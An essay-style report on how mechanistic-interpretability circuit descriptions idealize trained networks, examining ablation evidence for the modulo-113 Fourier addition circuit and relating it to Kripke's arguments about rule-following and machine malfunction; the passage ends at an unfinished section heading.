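# Idealization in descriptions of neural-network circuits and the standards of correctness it may assume

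## What a circuit description leaves out, and when that counts as a mistake

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial-intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network by working out what its internal parts do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, points out that engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore have to examine the trained network to find out what it learned. Early studies dealt with networks that process images, and researchers later extended the work to language models and to small networks that do arithmetic. Work on a small network usually produces a circuit description, which describes the network's weights and activations as steps of a simpler algorithm.

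The fit between the algorithm and the network is hardly ever perfect. The algorithm may use exact cosines where the network has numbers close to cosines, or always give the right sum where the network occasionally gives a wrong one. Researchers often call the difference "noise", which implies that the algorithm is what the network really does and everything else is interference. Whether anything in the network justifies this view is close to a question that the philosopher Saul Kripke raised about people in his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein.

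### The parts of a network

A neural network multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats these steps several times. The multipliers are called weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The intermediate results, which vary with the input, are called activations. In a network that chooses among a fixed set of answers, the last step yields a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the network gives the answer with the highest logit.

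Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Modulo 5, the only numbers are 0 to 4, and 3 + 4 is 2 because counting starts again at 0 after 4. A network that adds modulo 5 has five logits, one for each possible answer. Suppose that for 3 + 4 it gives a logit of 4.1 to 0, 3.9 to 2, and 0 to each of the others. It then narrowly chooses the wrong answer, 0.

The loss is the number that training reduces. It is calculated from probabilities, which come from raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Here that gives about 54 percent to the answer 0 and 44 percent to the answer 2. The loss on the question is minus the natural logarithm of the labeled answer's probability, which is 0.83 with the label 2. With the label 0, the same logits would give 0.63. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of questions on which the highest logit falls on the labeled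 answer. Neither figure can be calculated from the network alone, because both require labels from outside it.

Ablation is the main tool for finding out what a part of a network does. The researcher replaces some of the network's activity with zero, an average or another stand-in, and sees what changes. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, count it among the interventions researchers use to infer a component's role from its effect on behavior.

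A circuit description makes a claim about how a network computes its answers, as well as what those answers are. Two networks could give identical answers when adding modulo 5, even if one stores all 25 sums and the other turns each number into an angle and combines the angles. The second method is roughly how researchers describe a well-known network that adds modulo 113. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates behavioral faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps of the explanation also closely match the model's activations layer by layer. This report uses "fidelity" as the general word for how closely a description matches the network's own behavior, including its mistakes.

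### Idealization, abstraction and approximation

Philosophers of science distinguish several ways a description can depart from its object. Podlaskowski and Jones (2012), in *Idealizing, Abstracting, And Semantic Dispositionalism*, treat idealization as replacing some quantity in a system with one the system does not have. A physicist who treats a pendulum bob as having no size idealizes it. Abstraction leaves a quantity out without replacing it. Models of planetary motion, for example, do not specify the planets' temperatures, which is different from setting them to zero.

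An approximation is an inexact description of the system itself. Norton (2012), *Approximation and Idealization*, gives the example of a body of unit mass that falls from rest through a thin medium. Its speed at time t is (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k is a friction coefficient. This expands to gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − ..., and early in the fall, when k is small, the first term is nearly accurate. With k at 0.1 per second, gt is about 5 percent too high after one second. Saying that the body's speed is roughly gt is an approximation, whereas saying "consider a body falling in a vacuum, whose speed is exactly gt" introduces a second body. For Norton, an idealization is a second system of this kind, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first.

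For networks, the two definitions of idealization are nearly equivalent. "These weights are close to cosines" is an approximation, while "These weights are cosines" is an idealization, which can be read as attributing to the network a property it lacks or as describing a different network that nobody has trained. How well this fictitious network can stand in for the real one depends on the question. In Norton's example, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when the question is about stacking, but not when it is about floating. Similarly, a network with exact cosines might match the real network's average loss very well but be useless for predicting which sums the real one gets wrong.

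Ablating a component to test a description that omits it tends to turn an abstraction into an idealization, often without remark. Abstraction looks safer because a description that merely omits a component contains no false claim about it. But to check the description, a researcher has to run the network without the component, which means replacing its activity with zero or an average, a value it did not have. Podlaskowski and Jones make the same point about laws that hold "in the absence of" some factor. They argue that declaring a feature absent attributes something to the system, and so belongs with idealization.

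The remainder is whatever the network does that the circuit description leaves out. Having a remainder is no objection to the description, because a description without one would be a copy of the network.

### Discrepancy and error

A discrepancy is a difference between a network and its circuit description. It counts against the description, just as a wrongly predicted planetary position counts against the astronomer's model and not the planet. An error is a difference between the network and its target function, the function whose values count as the right answers, and it counts against the network. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024), an essay on neural networks and usefulness, holds that neural networks can be right or wrong only relative to a target function.

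Very often, though, D is "it computes T". The two comparisons then have the same right-hand side and give the same result on every question.

Suppose a network adds modulo 5 correctly on 24 of the 25 ordered pairs but answers 0 to 3 + 4. It correctly answers 2 to 4 + 3. One researcher describes the network as adding modulo 5 (D1). Another notices the error, assumes that order doesn't matter, and describes the network as adding modulo 5 except that it answers 0 when given 3 and 4 in either order (D2).

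| Question | Network (N) | Sum modulo 5 (T) | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 + 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| the other 23 | the sum | the sum | the sum | the sum |

A discrepancy between the description and the network is different from an error by the network, though the two are easy to confuse under D1 because both occur at 3 + 4. Under D2, the network's error is still at 3 + 4, where the description matches it, but the discrepancy is at 4 + 3, where the network is right and the description is false. Both descriptions match the network on 24 of 25 questions, so they are equally faithful to its answers. A third researcher who writes "adds modulo 5, but gives 0 to 3 + 4" matches all 25, and the network's accuracy is still 24 out of 25.

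The confusion causes some errors in interpreting ablations. Suppose that ablating one small component changes the network's answer to 3 + 4 from 0 to 2. Accuracy rises to 25 out of 25, while agreement with the original network falls to 24. A researcher who tracks only accuracy will conclude that the component was noise and that removing it revealed the true algorithm. But the ablation has made the network more like T and less like the original, which counts as cleaning only if the researcher has already decided that T is what the network computes.

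### One error, or another function

We can describe the unablated network as adding modulo 5 with one error, or as computing without error a function g that agrees with addition modulo 5 everywhere except at (3, 4), where g is 0.

The second way of putting it has serious defenders in the philosophy of computation. In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2020) considers an electronic gate that was built to compute AND (output 1 only if both inputs are 1) but that, after a physical change, computes OR (output 1 if at least one input is 1). Dewhurst does not deny that the gate has malfunctioned, but claims that it now computes OR, the rule its present structure embodies, rather than computing AND badly. In *How to Explain Miscomputation*, Tucker (2018) keeps the notion that Dewhurst discards, and holds that to miscompute is to compute in a way that violates a norm. This requires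 separate accounts of what a system computes, which its own makeup fixes, and what it should compute, which may depend on things around it. The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, because neither philosopher thinks the gate's own structure determines what it should compute.

The full table of 25 answers covers every input the network can receive, so it shows conclusively that the network's input-output behavior matches g and not addition. It does not show how the network computes its answers, or whether 0 was the wrong answer to give.

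The weights might not settle whether the 0 is a mistake. Suppose that one shared mechanism produces all 25 sums and that a single stray weight pushes up the logit for 0 when the input is 3 + 4. Then "adds, plus something else" would be a better description than an unstructured list of 25 answers. But an engineer who wanted g might well have built an adder with this patch, using the same weights, and then the 0 would be correct.

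Learning that the 0 is a fluke doesn't show that it is a mistake either. If researchers trained the network again from a hundred random starting points and no other copy gave 0 to 3 + 4, they would have good grounds for calling the answer an accident of one training run. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) warn that when people excuse human failures as limits of memory or attention that leave the underlying competence intact, the excuses need independent support, or else they merely protect a favored theory. The retrainings would independently support calling the 0 unusual, but calling it wrong requires a standard of correctness, meaning whatever makes some answers right and others mistakes.

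### Plus, quus and the word "should"

Kripke's skeptic asks where any such standard comes from. In his example, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. The skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus, where x quus y is x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition, so if she wants to go on as before, perhaps she should say 5. The skeptic agrees that this is silly, but asks what fact about her makes it false.

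More observation would not answer the skeptic's question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses that the skeptic already grants perfect memory of past use and access to every fact about the speaker's mind and behavior that might be relevant. Interpretability researchers come unusually close to having this much information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that these researchers know the weights exactly, can compute the output for any input, and can repeat any experiment perfectly.

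Predicting what a network will answer is separate from deciding what it should answer. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reports that small machines trained on binary addition with inputs of at most ten symbols agreed with addition on the sums they had met but departed from it on longer ones, more so at the higher bits. The paper calls the result "a quus". Training on inputs of up to twenty symbols almost eliminated it. A test on hundred-bit numbers showed what the machines do, and the skeptic does not dispute that finding. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) use Kripke's argument chiefly against inferring a rule from success on a finite set of examples, which is also largely a worry about unseen cases. But they add that the argument concerns what determines the target in the first place. That question remains even for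 the modulo-5 network, which has no unseen cases. Anyone can predict all its answers with certainty and still ask whether it should have output 2.

Kripke distinguishes what a speaker will answer from what she should answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say she is wrong, but if her habits alone determine what she means by "+", she means addition without carrying, and 28 is right. Philosophers dispute whether meaning imposes obligations, but most accept that it makes some uses correct and others incorrect, which is enough to raise the problem.

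Engineers can reply that a network means nothing by "+", and that "error" just records a failure to match the labels its trainers wrote because they wanted sums modulo 5. This seems right as an account of the word "error". Barman and colleagues note that a speaker answers to a continuing practice of correction, whereas a model at test time faces only a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgments. But the reply doesn't justify researchers in using the errors to sort the weights into algorithm and noise. That is a claim about N, and the labels are not part of N. So wherever researchers call part of a real network noise, one has to ask what standard they are measuring it against, who supplied that standard, and whether their description could do without it.

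## A transformer that adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a small network adds modulo 113, and much later work followed their approach. They describe the circuit with a single formula made of cosines. To test it, they removed from the network whatever the formula leaves out. The loss went down, which they took as support for the description. This support is weaker than it looks, because the loss measures how well the network's answers match the true sums, not how well the formula describes the network.

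### The network and its formula

The network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a single layer. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, and gives a logit to each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) ordered pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. They went through the training pairs 40,000 times and used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so a weight stays large only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the shrinking.

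The model first converts each number into a list of 128 values, called its embedding. An attention layer then carries information about both numbers to the position of the equals sign. There, each of 512 neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A final set of weights converts the neurons' outputs into logits.

The description places the numbers on a circle. For a frequency k, each step of 1 is k/113 of a full turn, an angle of w_k = 2πk/113. With k = 14, a step is 44.6 degrees. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. Leaving out full turns, 60 is at 156.1 degrees and 70 is at 242.1. The angles add up to 398.2 degrees, which is the same direction as 38.2 degrees, the position of 17. The wrap-around at 113 needs no separate operation, because 113 steps make exactly 14 full turns.

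The network has no angles to add, only sines and cosines of them, which the embedding supplies. Call the two numbers a and b, and their angles x = w_k a and y = w_k b. The network then needs the school identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For inputs 60 and 70, the first line is (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786, the cosine of 38.2 degrees. According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention layer and the neurons carry out these multiplications.

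The same kind of identity then gives a score to each candidate answer c, whose angle is z = w_k c:

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

For any one candidate c, cos z and sin z are constants that can be stored in the final weights, so this step needs only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The score is 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 for every other candidate.

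At a single frequency, a wrong answer may score only slightly less than the right one. At frequency 14, the answers 9 and 25, each 8 away from the correct answer 17, score 0.998, while 17 scores 1. The network widens the gap by adding waves of several frequencies. Any list of 113 values can be written as a constant plus waves of 56 frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues found that this network relies on five of them, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call the key frequencies. They named the procedure the Fourier multiplication algorithm.

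Suppose all five waves have the same height, and write d for the distance a + b − c, counted modulo 113. The total score then depends only on d:

| d | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

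In the example, 17 scores 5. Its neighbors 16 and 18 score −1.97, well below the average of 0 across all 113 candidates. The next-highest score is 2.59, for 1 and 33, which are both 16 away from 17. (The paper's appendix gives −0.56 for frequency 52 at d = 16, apparently a slip.)

The right answer, 17, therefore leads its closest rivals, 1 and 33, by 2.41. Something outside the formula would have to raise one of them by more than that relative to 17 to change the answer. The loss is more sensitive, since it depends on e raised to the margin. A margin of 2.41 makes 17 about 11 times as probable as each of the two rivals. If all five waves were seven times as tall, every answer would stay the same, but 17 would be about 20 million times as probable as each of the two, and the loss would be far lower.

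### How close the network comes

The network's actual waves differ in height and are only approximately sinusoidal. For each key frequency, the final weights read a cosine part and a sine part from the neurons, along ten directions in all. The researchers compared each of these ten readings with a single exact term in a + b and reported the fraction of variance explained, which is 100 percent for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than a constant. The ten figures run from 93.2 to 98.2 percent. For the logits as a whole, a fitted sum of five cosines explains 95 percent of the variance. Because variance is a squared quantity, the unexplained 5 percent corresponds to a typical error of √0.05, or about 22 percent of the typical variation in the logits.

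At frequency 52, the cosine direction contains 60.5 cos(w a) cos(w b) − 65.5 sin(w a) sin(w b). The identity for cos(w(a+b)) requires the two coefficients to be equal, but the paper rounds the expression to 63.0 cos(w(a+b)). The rounding omits −2.5 cos(w(a−b)), which depends on the difference of the two numbers. The rounded formula depends only on their sum, so it gives 20 + 30 and 10 + 40 identical scores. In the network, the omitted term is about 2.0 for the first question and −0.9 for the second, compared with an amplitude of 63. The paper's 63.0 is therefore a mild idealization, and the omitted term accounts for only a small part of the unexplained variance.

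The circuit description fits the neurons less well. The researchers approximated each neuron by a polynomial of degree at most two in sines and cosines of a single frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the polynomial explained more than 85 percent of the variance. The description includes nothing specific about the other 79. It also omits a sixth frequency that is clearly present in the embedding but that later parts of the network hardly use.

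These departures are only in the scores, and the network still adds correctly modulo 113 on every test pair. Its loss on the test pairs is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. If it got even one pair wrong, the right answer would have a probability of at most one half, and the loss on that pair would be at least 0.69. Averaged over all 12,769 pairs, that is about 0.00005, more than 200 times the loss the researchers measured. Some of the other networks they trained do make mistakes, and the two-layer ones averaged 99.6 percent accuracy.

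### The cleaned network adds better

To check that the formula captured what matters, Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with the corresponding parts of the algorithm, or deleted parts the algorithm does not use, and measured the loss again.

| Change to the network | Loss (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 |
| Replace 433 neurons by their polynomials | 2.48 |
| Pass only the ten readout directions on to the logits | 1.19 |
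| Delete all Fourier components of the logits outside the key frequencies | 0.724 |
| Keep only the neurons' cosine and sine terms in a + b | 0.554 |
| Replace the logits by the fitted sum of five cosines | 0.47 |

The polynomials raise the loss by 3 percent. Every other change lowers it, and the last cuts it to a fifth. The paper presents these tests as verifying that the approximations are faithful to the model's functionality.

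All these losses are measured against the true sums. A fall in loss therefore means that the altered network adds better but matches the original less closely, as with the modulo-5 network whose accuracy rose after an ablation.

Two rows of the table show this. A neuron's polynomial contains all the terms of one frequency, including those that depend on a or b alone. The stricter version keeps only the terms in a + b. It matches the neurons' activations less well, but its loss is less than a quarter of the full polynomial's. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extend the analysis to other kinds of arithmetic in *A Toy Model of Universality*. In their transformers trained on the same task, the terms in a + b accounted for about 17 percent of the variance in the neurons' activations, while all the terms in the key frequencies accounted for 92 percent.

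Discarding what the formula leaves out can lower the loss by removing variation in the margin, m, between the right answer and its closest rival. When a network is nearly certain of the right answer, its loss on a question is roughly e^(−m). Suppose that something outside the formula adds 2.3 to the margin on half the questions and subtracts 2.3 on the other half. The loss is then a tenth as large on the first half and ten times as large on the second, so the average is about five times what it would be with no variation. Removing the variation cuts the loss to a fifth, about what happened here. The arithmetic is the same whether the variation is left over from training or is the regular working of a second mechanism, as long as it doesn't favor the right answer on average.

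Doubling every logit would lower the loss far more. According to a footnote in the paper, once accuracy is perfect, the easiest way to reduce the loss further is to scale up the logits. But the lower loss would not mean that the doubled network reveals what the original was doing.

The description also leaves out a path that goes around the neurons straight to the logits. Replacing this path's contribution with an average raises the loss to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷, and replacing it with zero raises it to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷. "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" calls this a significant increase, but from such a small baseline that it can be ignored. That may well be right, but if a nearly fourfold rise is too small to matter, it is hard to see why the fivefold fall in the table should count as confirmation.

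In the follow-up, the result isn't stable. Chughtai and colleagues write that removing the parts they predict are noise leaves the loss unchanged or, often, lowers it. For a network that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects, they replaced the logits with the algorithm's prediction, which explained 84.8 percent of the variance, and the loss fell by 70 percent. For the transformers that add modulo 113, the loss rose. Averaged over four of them, it was 2.67 × 10⁻⁷ for the full networks and 0.0212 after keeping only the algorithm's part, roughly 80,000 times as large. One bad run could dominate an average of four, and a loss of 0.02 is still compatible with mostly correct answers. But if a fall in loss is evidence that the removed part was noise, this rise should be evidence that the part removed from these transformers was not.

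### Measuring closeness to the original

Language models are often wrong, so researchers who look for circuits in them have had to distinguish more explicitly between matching the model and performing the task correctly. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measures faithfulness by how similar the ablated model's outputs are to the full model's. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) separates faithfulness from how well a circuit performs a task. One of its measures is the average, over examples, of the gap between the model's score and the circuit's score.

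The order of those two steps matters. Nanda and colleagues report the average loss before and after each change. When they replaced the 433 neurons with polynomials, the average loss changed by only 3 percent. The polynomials may match the neurons closely, but the average would also change little if the loss rose on some pairs and fell by nearly as much on others. Averaging the size of the change on each pair would distinguish the two cases.

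The benchmark *MIB* (2025) splits faithfulness into two metrics, both of which start from the ratio of the circuit's preference for the correct answer to the full model's. The first metric increases with the ratio, while the second measures the ratio's distance from 1 in either direction. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the second when the aim is to explain the full algorithm behind a behavior, even an undesirable one. As a rough illustration, if each average loss in the table came from a single question with one close rival answer, the correct answer's margin would be 15.2 for the original and 16.9 for the version with five fitted cosines, a ratio of 1.11. The extra 0.11 counts as a gain on the first metric and a discrepancy on the second.

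By that division, the paper's measures of fidelity are the fractions of variance explained: 93 to 98 percent for the readout directions, 95 percent for the logits, and over 85 percent for most neurons. One can add the residue left after rebuilding the final weights from the ten cosine and sine directions, which is less than 0.55 percent of the weights' overall size. None of these figures depends on the true sums, so they would measure the same thing if the network had learned some other function.

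How faithful the cleaned network is depends on what one compares. It agrees with the original on every test answer, since both networks' losses (0.47 × 10⁻⁷ for the cleaned one) are too low to allow a mistake. The probabilities are also nearly identical, because both networks put almost all the probability on the same answer. The logits differ by 5 percent of the variance. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on explanations of this kind, treats faithfulness as a matter of degree and leaves the choice of metric to the situation. The cosine formula perfectly predicts the network's answers, but so does the description "it adds modulo 113". For someone studying how the network computes its logits, the formula leaves 5 percent of their variance unexplained.

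Even a score that compares outputs with the original model's can mislead. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes pairs of equal-sized circuits in which the one with the better faithfulness score reproduced the model's behavior less well on new prompts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a stricter condition, under which the output should survive the removal of any selection of the supposedly unimportant components, including all of them together. Nanda and colleagues mostly removed the whole remainder of a given part at once, so their tests would not have revealed whether two pieces of it cancelled each other.

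### Why the inference is still reasonable

Nanda and colleagues had evidence for their description beyond the falling loss. They found periodic structure in the embedding, the attention layer, the neurons and the logits, with the same few frequencies in each. The final weights consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at those frequencies. The neurons fall into groups, and each group feeds the logits at its own frequency. These findings are not fully independent, since they all come from analyzing one network in terms of sines and cosines, but a wrong description would be unlikely to fit at every stage.

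The strongest ablation result came from removing the ten readout directions, which raised the loss to 5.27. This is worse than guessing, since giving all 113 answers equal probability produces a loss of 4.73. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, learned different sets of three or four frequencies. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it in each network.

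A defender therefore doesn't need the improvement, only the fact that deleting the remainder does no harm while deleting the key frequencies ruins performance. This shows that the network's success at addition comes from the key frequencies, not the remainder. Training also selected for success at addition, so the network's history gives a reason to describe first the part that produces it. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that some of the remainder in their own networks, the terms in the neurons that don't fit, may be a side product of doing multiplication with neurons that can only cut off negative totals. Later work on modular addition gives a fuller account of what the neurons do.

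I think this defense justifies putting the cosines at the center of the description. It does not justify the phrase "fully reverse engineer" in the paper's abstract. Nanda writes in a self-review posted with an earlier write-up of the work, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, that he and his co-authors didn't fully understand some details of even this model. The fit also varies a good deal between networks. One network trained on 80 percent of the pairs had a loss of 5.83 × 10⁻⁷, so it too answered its test pairs correctly, but a sum of cosines at its key frequencies explained only 63.9 percent of the variance in its logits.

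### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

The paper also uses the word "noise" in its account of how the network learned to add. Early in training, the network answered all the training pairs correctly and nearly all the others wrongly. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the others climbed to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. To find out whether the change was as sudden as it looked, Nanda and colleagues turned their ablations into two measurements they could make at any point in training.

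Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the terms in a + b at the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs alone when the logits keep everything except the key frequencies. A network that has memorized its training pairs should have a low excluded loss, because the memorized information is spread across all the frequencies and removing five of them has little effect.

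For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorizing. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose while the training loss stayed flat. The network still answered the training pairs correctly but relied more and more on the key frequencies. Restricted loss began to fall in the same period, although the network's performance on unseen pairs had not yet improved. "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" calls this period circuit formation. Cleanup followed, from about 9,400 to 14,000 passes, when the weights shrank sharply and the test loss suddenly dropped. The paper explains that the cosine algorithm needs smaller weights than the stored list, so weight decay removes the list once the algorithm can replace it.

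According to a caption in the paper, the network learns how to generalize, apart from removing noise, before cleanup, the phase in which it removes that noise. The noise is the memorized list. Shortly before cleanup, the list still affected the network's answers and caused many of the wrong ones. But it had also produced the right answers on the training pairs, the only pairs whose labels training used. The list is a mistake only when judged against the whole addition table, and the researchers supplied the other 70 percent of that table themselves.

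The ablation results for the finished network can be stated without using correct addition as the standard. The network gives the true sum for every test pair, so calculating the loss against the intact network's answers instead of the true sums leaves every figure in the ablation table unchanged. "Noise" then means activity whose removal leaves those answers as they were. This substitution fails just before cleanup. Removing the memorized list at that point improves the network's score against the true sums but worsens its score against the answers it was giving at the time, because the removal changes those answers.

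## Kripke's machine that fell from the sky

Shortly before cleanup, the modulo-113 network contained both a memorized list of sums and a circuit that adds. Nanda and colleagues call the list noise, but someone else could describe the same weights as a lookup table with an unfinished adder interfering with it. Kripke argued in the 1980s that nothing inside a machine determines which of two such descriptions is correct. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whatever it is made of, and especially against the version that compares the mind to a program running on the brain.

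Kripke put the argument in a footnote of about a page and a half in his 1982 book and expanded it in lectures two years later. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs it from a transcript of a lecture in Austria, where Kripke stressed that he was speaking for himself and not for Wittgenstein. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, also draws on the lectures. He notes in a later article, *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (2018), that the 2011 paper separates Kripke's claims from his own only where it quotes Kripke directly, so Burgess is the safer guide to Kripke's own view.

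### Limited memory

Kripke objects to the proposal that a machine multiplies if it gives the product of every pair of numbers, because no machine with a fixed amount of memory does so. Such a machine is a finite automaton, which has a limited number of internal states. Its current state and next input determine what it does next.

A finite automaton can add numbers of any length, because it reads both numbers digit by digit from the right and has to store only whether to carry a 1. Multiplication requires more memory, and a machine with 50 states cannot multiply 2^60 by itself. In binary, 2^60 is a 1 followed by 60 zeros, and its square is a 1 followed by 120 zeros. After the machine reads the leading 1 of both numbers, the rest of its input is blank, and it must write 59 more zeros and then a 1. Within 50 blank steps it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself.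 It has written only zeros up to that point, so it will write zeros forever. A machine with more states fails in the same way on larger numbers.

The brain has limited storage too. If multiplying meant giving the product in every case, nobody would ever have multiplied anything.

### Breakdowns

A functionalist can answer that the right model is a Turing machine, which has unlimited memory. But a Turing machine is an abstract object. Kripke thought "Turing program" would be a better name for it, because it is something that hardware carries out, and no hardware carries it out perfectly. Real machines sometimes malfunction and eventually stop working for good, so a real machine's behavior over its whole existence fits many functions.

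Burgess's example is a function he calls nultiplication, which gives the product when the inputs are below some enormous number N, and 0 otherwise. He suggests making N a power of ten greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. That is too small, since 10^100 would qualify and encryption software routinely multiplies numbers with hundreds of digits. But we can choose an N with more digits than anyone could ever write down. Then any machine or person that has always given the right product has also always given the right "nultiple".

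### Malfunctioning considered as what?

Kripke objects to the obvious response, which is to set the breakdowns aside and say that the machine multiplies because it would give the product if nothing went wrong. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and there are no physical facts about what an object is supposed to do. Burgess calls this objection the most crucial point in the whole discussion. On his formulation, "x is malfunctioning" is short for "x is malfunctioning if considered as an implementation of Turing program y".

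Suppose N is only 100, and a machine with a sticky gear shows 0 for 120 × 3. After someone oils the gear, the machine shows 360.

| Considered as | Sticky gear, shows 0 | Oiled gear, shows 360 |
|---|---|---|
| a multiplier | malfunctioning | working |
| a nultiplier | working | malfunctioning |

All four entries are true, and anyone can check them by examining the machine. But examining it gives no reason to read along one row rather than the other. If nothing went wrong, a multiplier would show 360 and a nultiplier would show 0, so anyone who uses "what it would show if nothing went wrong" to prove that the machine multiplies has already assumed that it does. Buechner's 2011 paper describes the same circle, in which we can idealize a machine's behavior only if we already know which function it computes, but we don't know which function that is without idealizing. Feser's *Kripke contra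 computationalism* (2012) adds that, relative to an eccentric enough program, a gear that does *not* stick could be the faulty one.

We rarely notice any of this because the machines around us have makers who intended them to do particular things. Kripke therefore imagines a machine that just fell from the sky. He thinks the brain is in the same position, since no engineer designed it and functionalists generally don't want to say that a god did. Burgess remarks that even a divine designer would help only if he had told us his intentions.

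### What carries over to a trained network

The argument about limited memory does not apply to a small network. The modulo-113 network has only 12,769 possible inputs, and a finite machine can easily store that many answers. Multiplication also depends on inputs that nobody will ever try, but every input to this network can be tried. If someone suggests that the network departs from modular addition at 57 + 68, running that input will show whether it does. A skeptic could invent a function that departs from modular addition at 113 + 5, but the network has no input for 113.

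Kripke's point about breakdowns applies to neural networks only in a changed form. Chips wear out, but weights are numbers and do not. The modulo-5 example network would give 0 for 3 + 4 on every working computer, so its error is not a hardware failure. The gap Kripke describes between a program and its hardware reappears one level up, between the circuit description and the weights. The five-cosine formula accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the modulo-113 network's logits, so the weights realize the formula imperfectly, much as a worn gear train imperfectly realizes multiplication.

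Kripke's point about malfunction applies in full to ablation, which runs the machine "as if nothing went wrong", because the researcher has to choose what counts as having gone wrong. Nanda and colleagues computed this both ways for their half-trained network. Restricted loss shows how the network would do if the memorized list did not interfere, and excluded loss shows how it would do on the training pairs if the adder did not interfere. Both measure the same weights, and neither reveals an undisturbed network underneath. The cosines the network was acquiring were unnecessary if it was a lookup table for the training pairs, and the list it was losing was unnecessary if it was an adder.

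Burgess mentions in passing that the full predicate needs a third variable, for how one reads a physical object as carrying out a program. That variable matters for networks too. Suppose the researchers renumbered the network's 113 symbols by doubling each number modulo 113, so that the symbol for 3 now stood for 6 and the symbol for 60 stood for 7. The network would still add perfectly, because doubling every number in a true sum leaves it true, but its key frequencies would change from 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 to 7, 39, 36, 21 and 26. If the researchers instead swapped only the symbols for 3 and 4, the same weights would make mistakes, since 1 + 2 would now give 4. Nobody finds this troubling, because the training data came with a numbering, but "this network uses frequency 14" is true only relative to that numbering.

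### Can inspection settle it?

Several readers objected that Feser was treating the computer as a sealed box. One, a former programmer, wrote that inputs and outputs may be ambiguous but logic gates are not, and that if we found a calculator on an alien planet, we could work out whether it added or quadded.

He is right about a good deal. A device that quadds has to do something different when a number reaches 57, and a device built only from the usual adding circuits has no part that does this. The evidence for the modulo-113 circuit is of the same type. The researchers examined how the weights work as well as the network's answers, so they could tell a network that combines angles from one that stores sums. Kripke's argument does not prevent anyone from finding out which of several programs a mechanism resembles most.

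The objection fails on a narrower point. Someone who fully inspected the machine with the sticky gear would find the gear and correctly predict 0 for 120 × 3, but would not learn whether the gear ought to be oiled. Another of Feser's readers describes a pocket calculator that shows "Error" when the numbers get too big. If its makers chose that message, the calculator is working properly. An identical calculator that fell from the sky might be an adder that fails above a certain size, or a flawless example of a machine that adds small numbers and shows "Error" for large ones. The circuits are the same under either description, so tracing them can't show which one is right.

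### Two replies about what computing is

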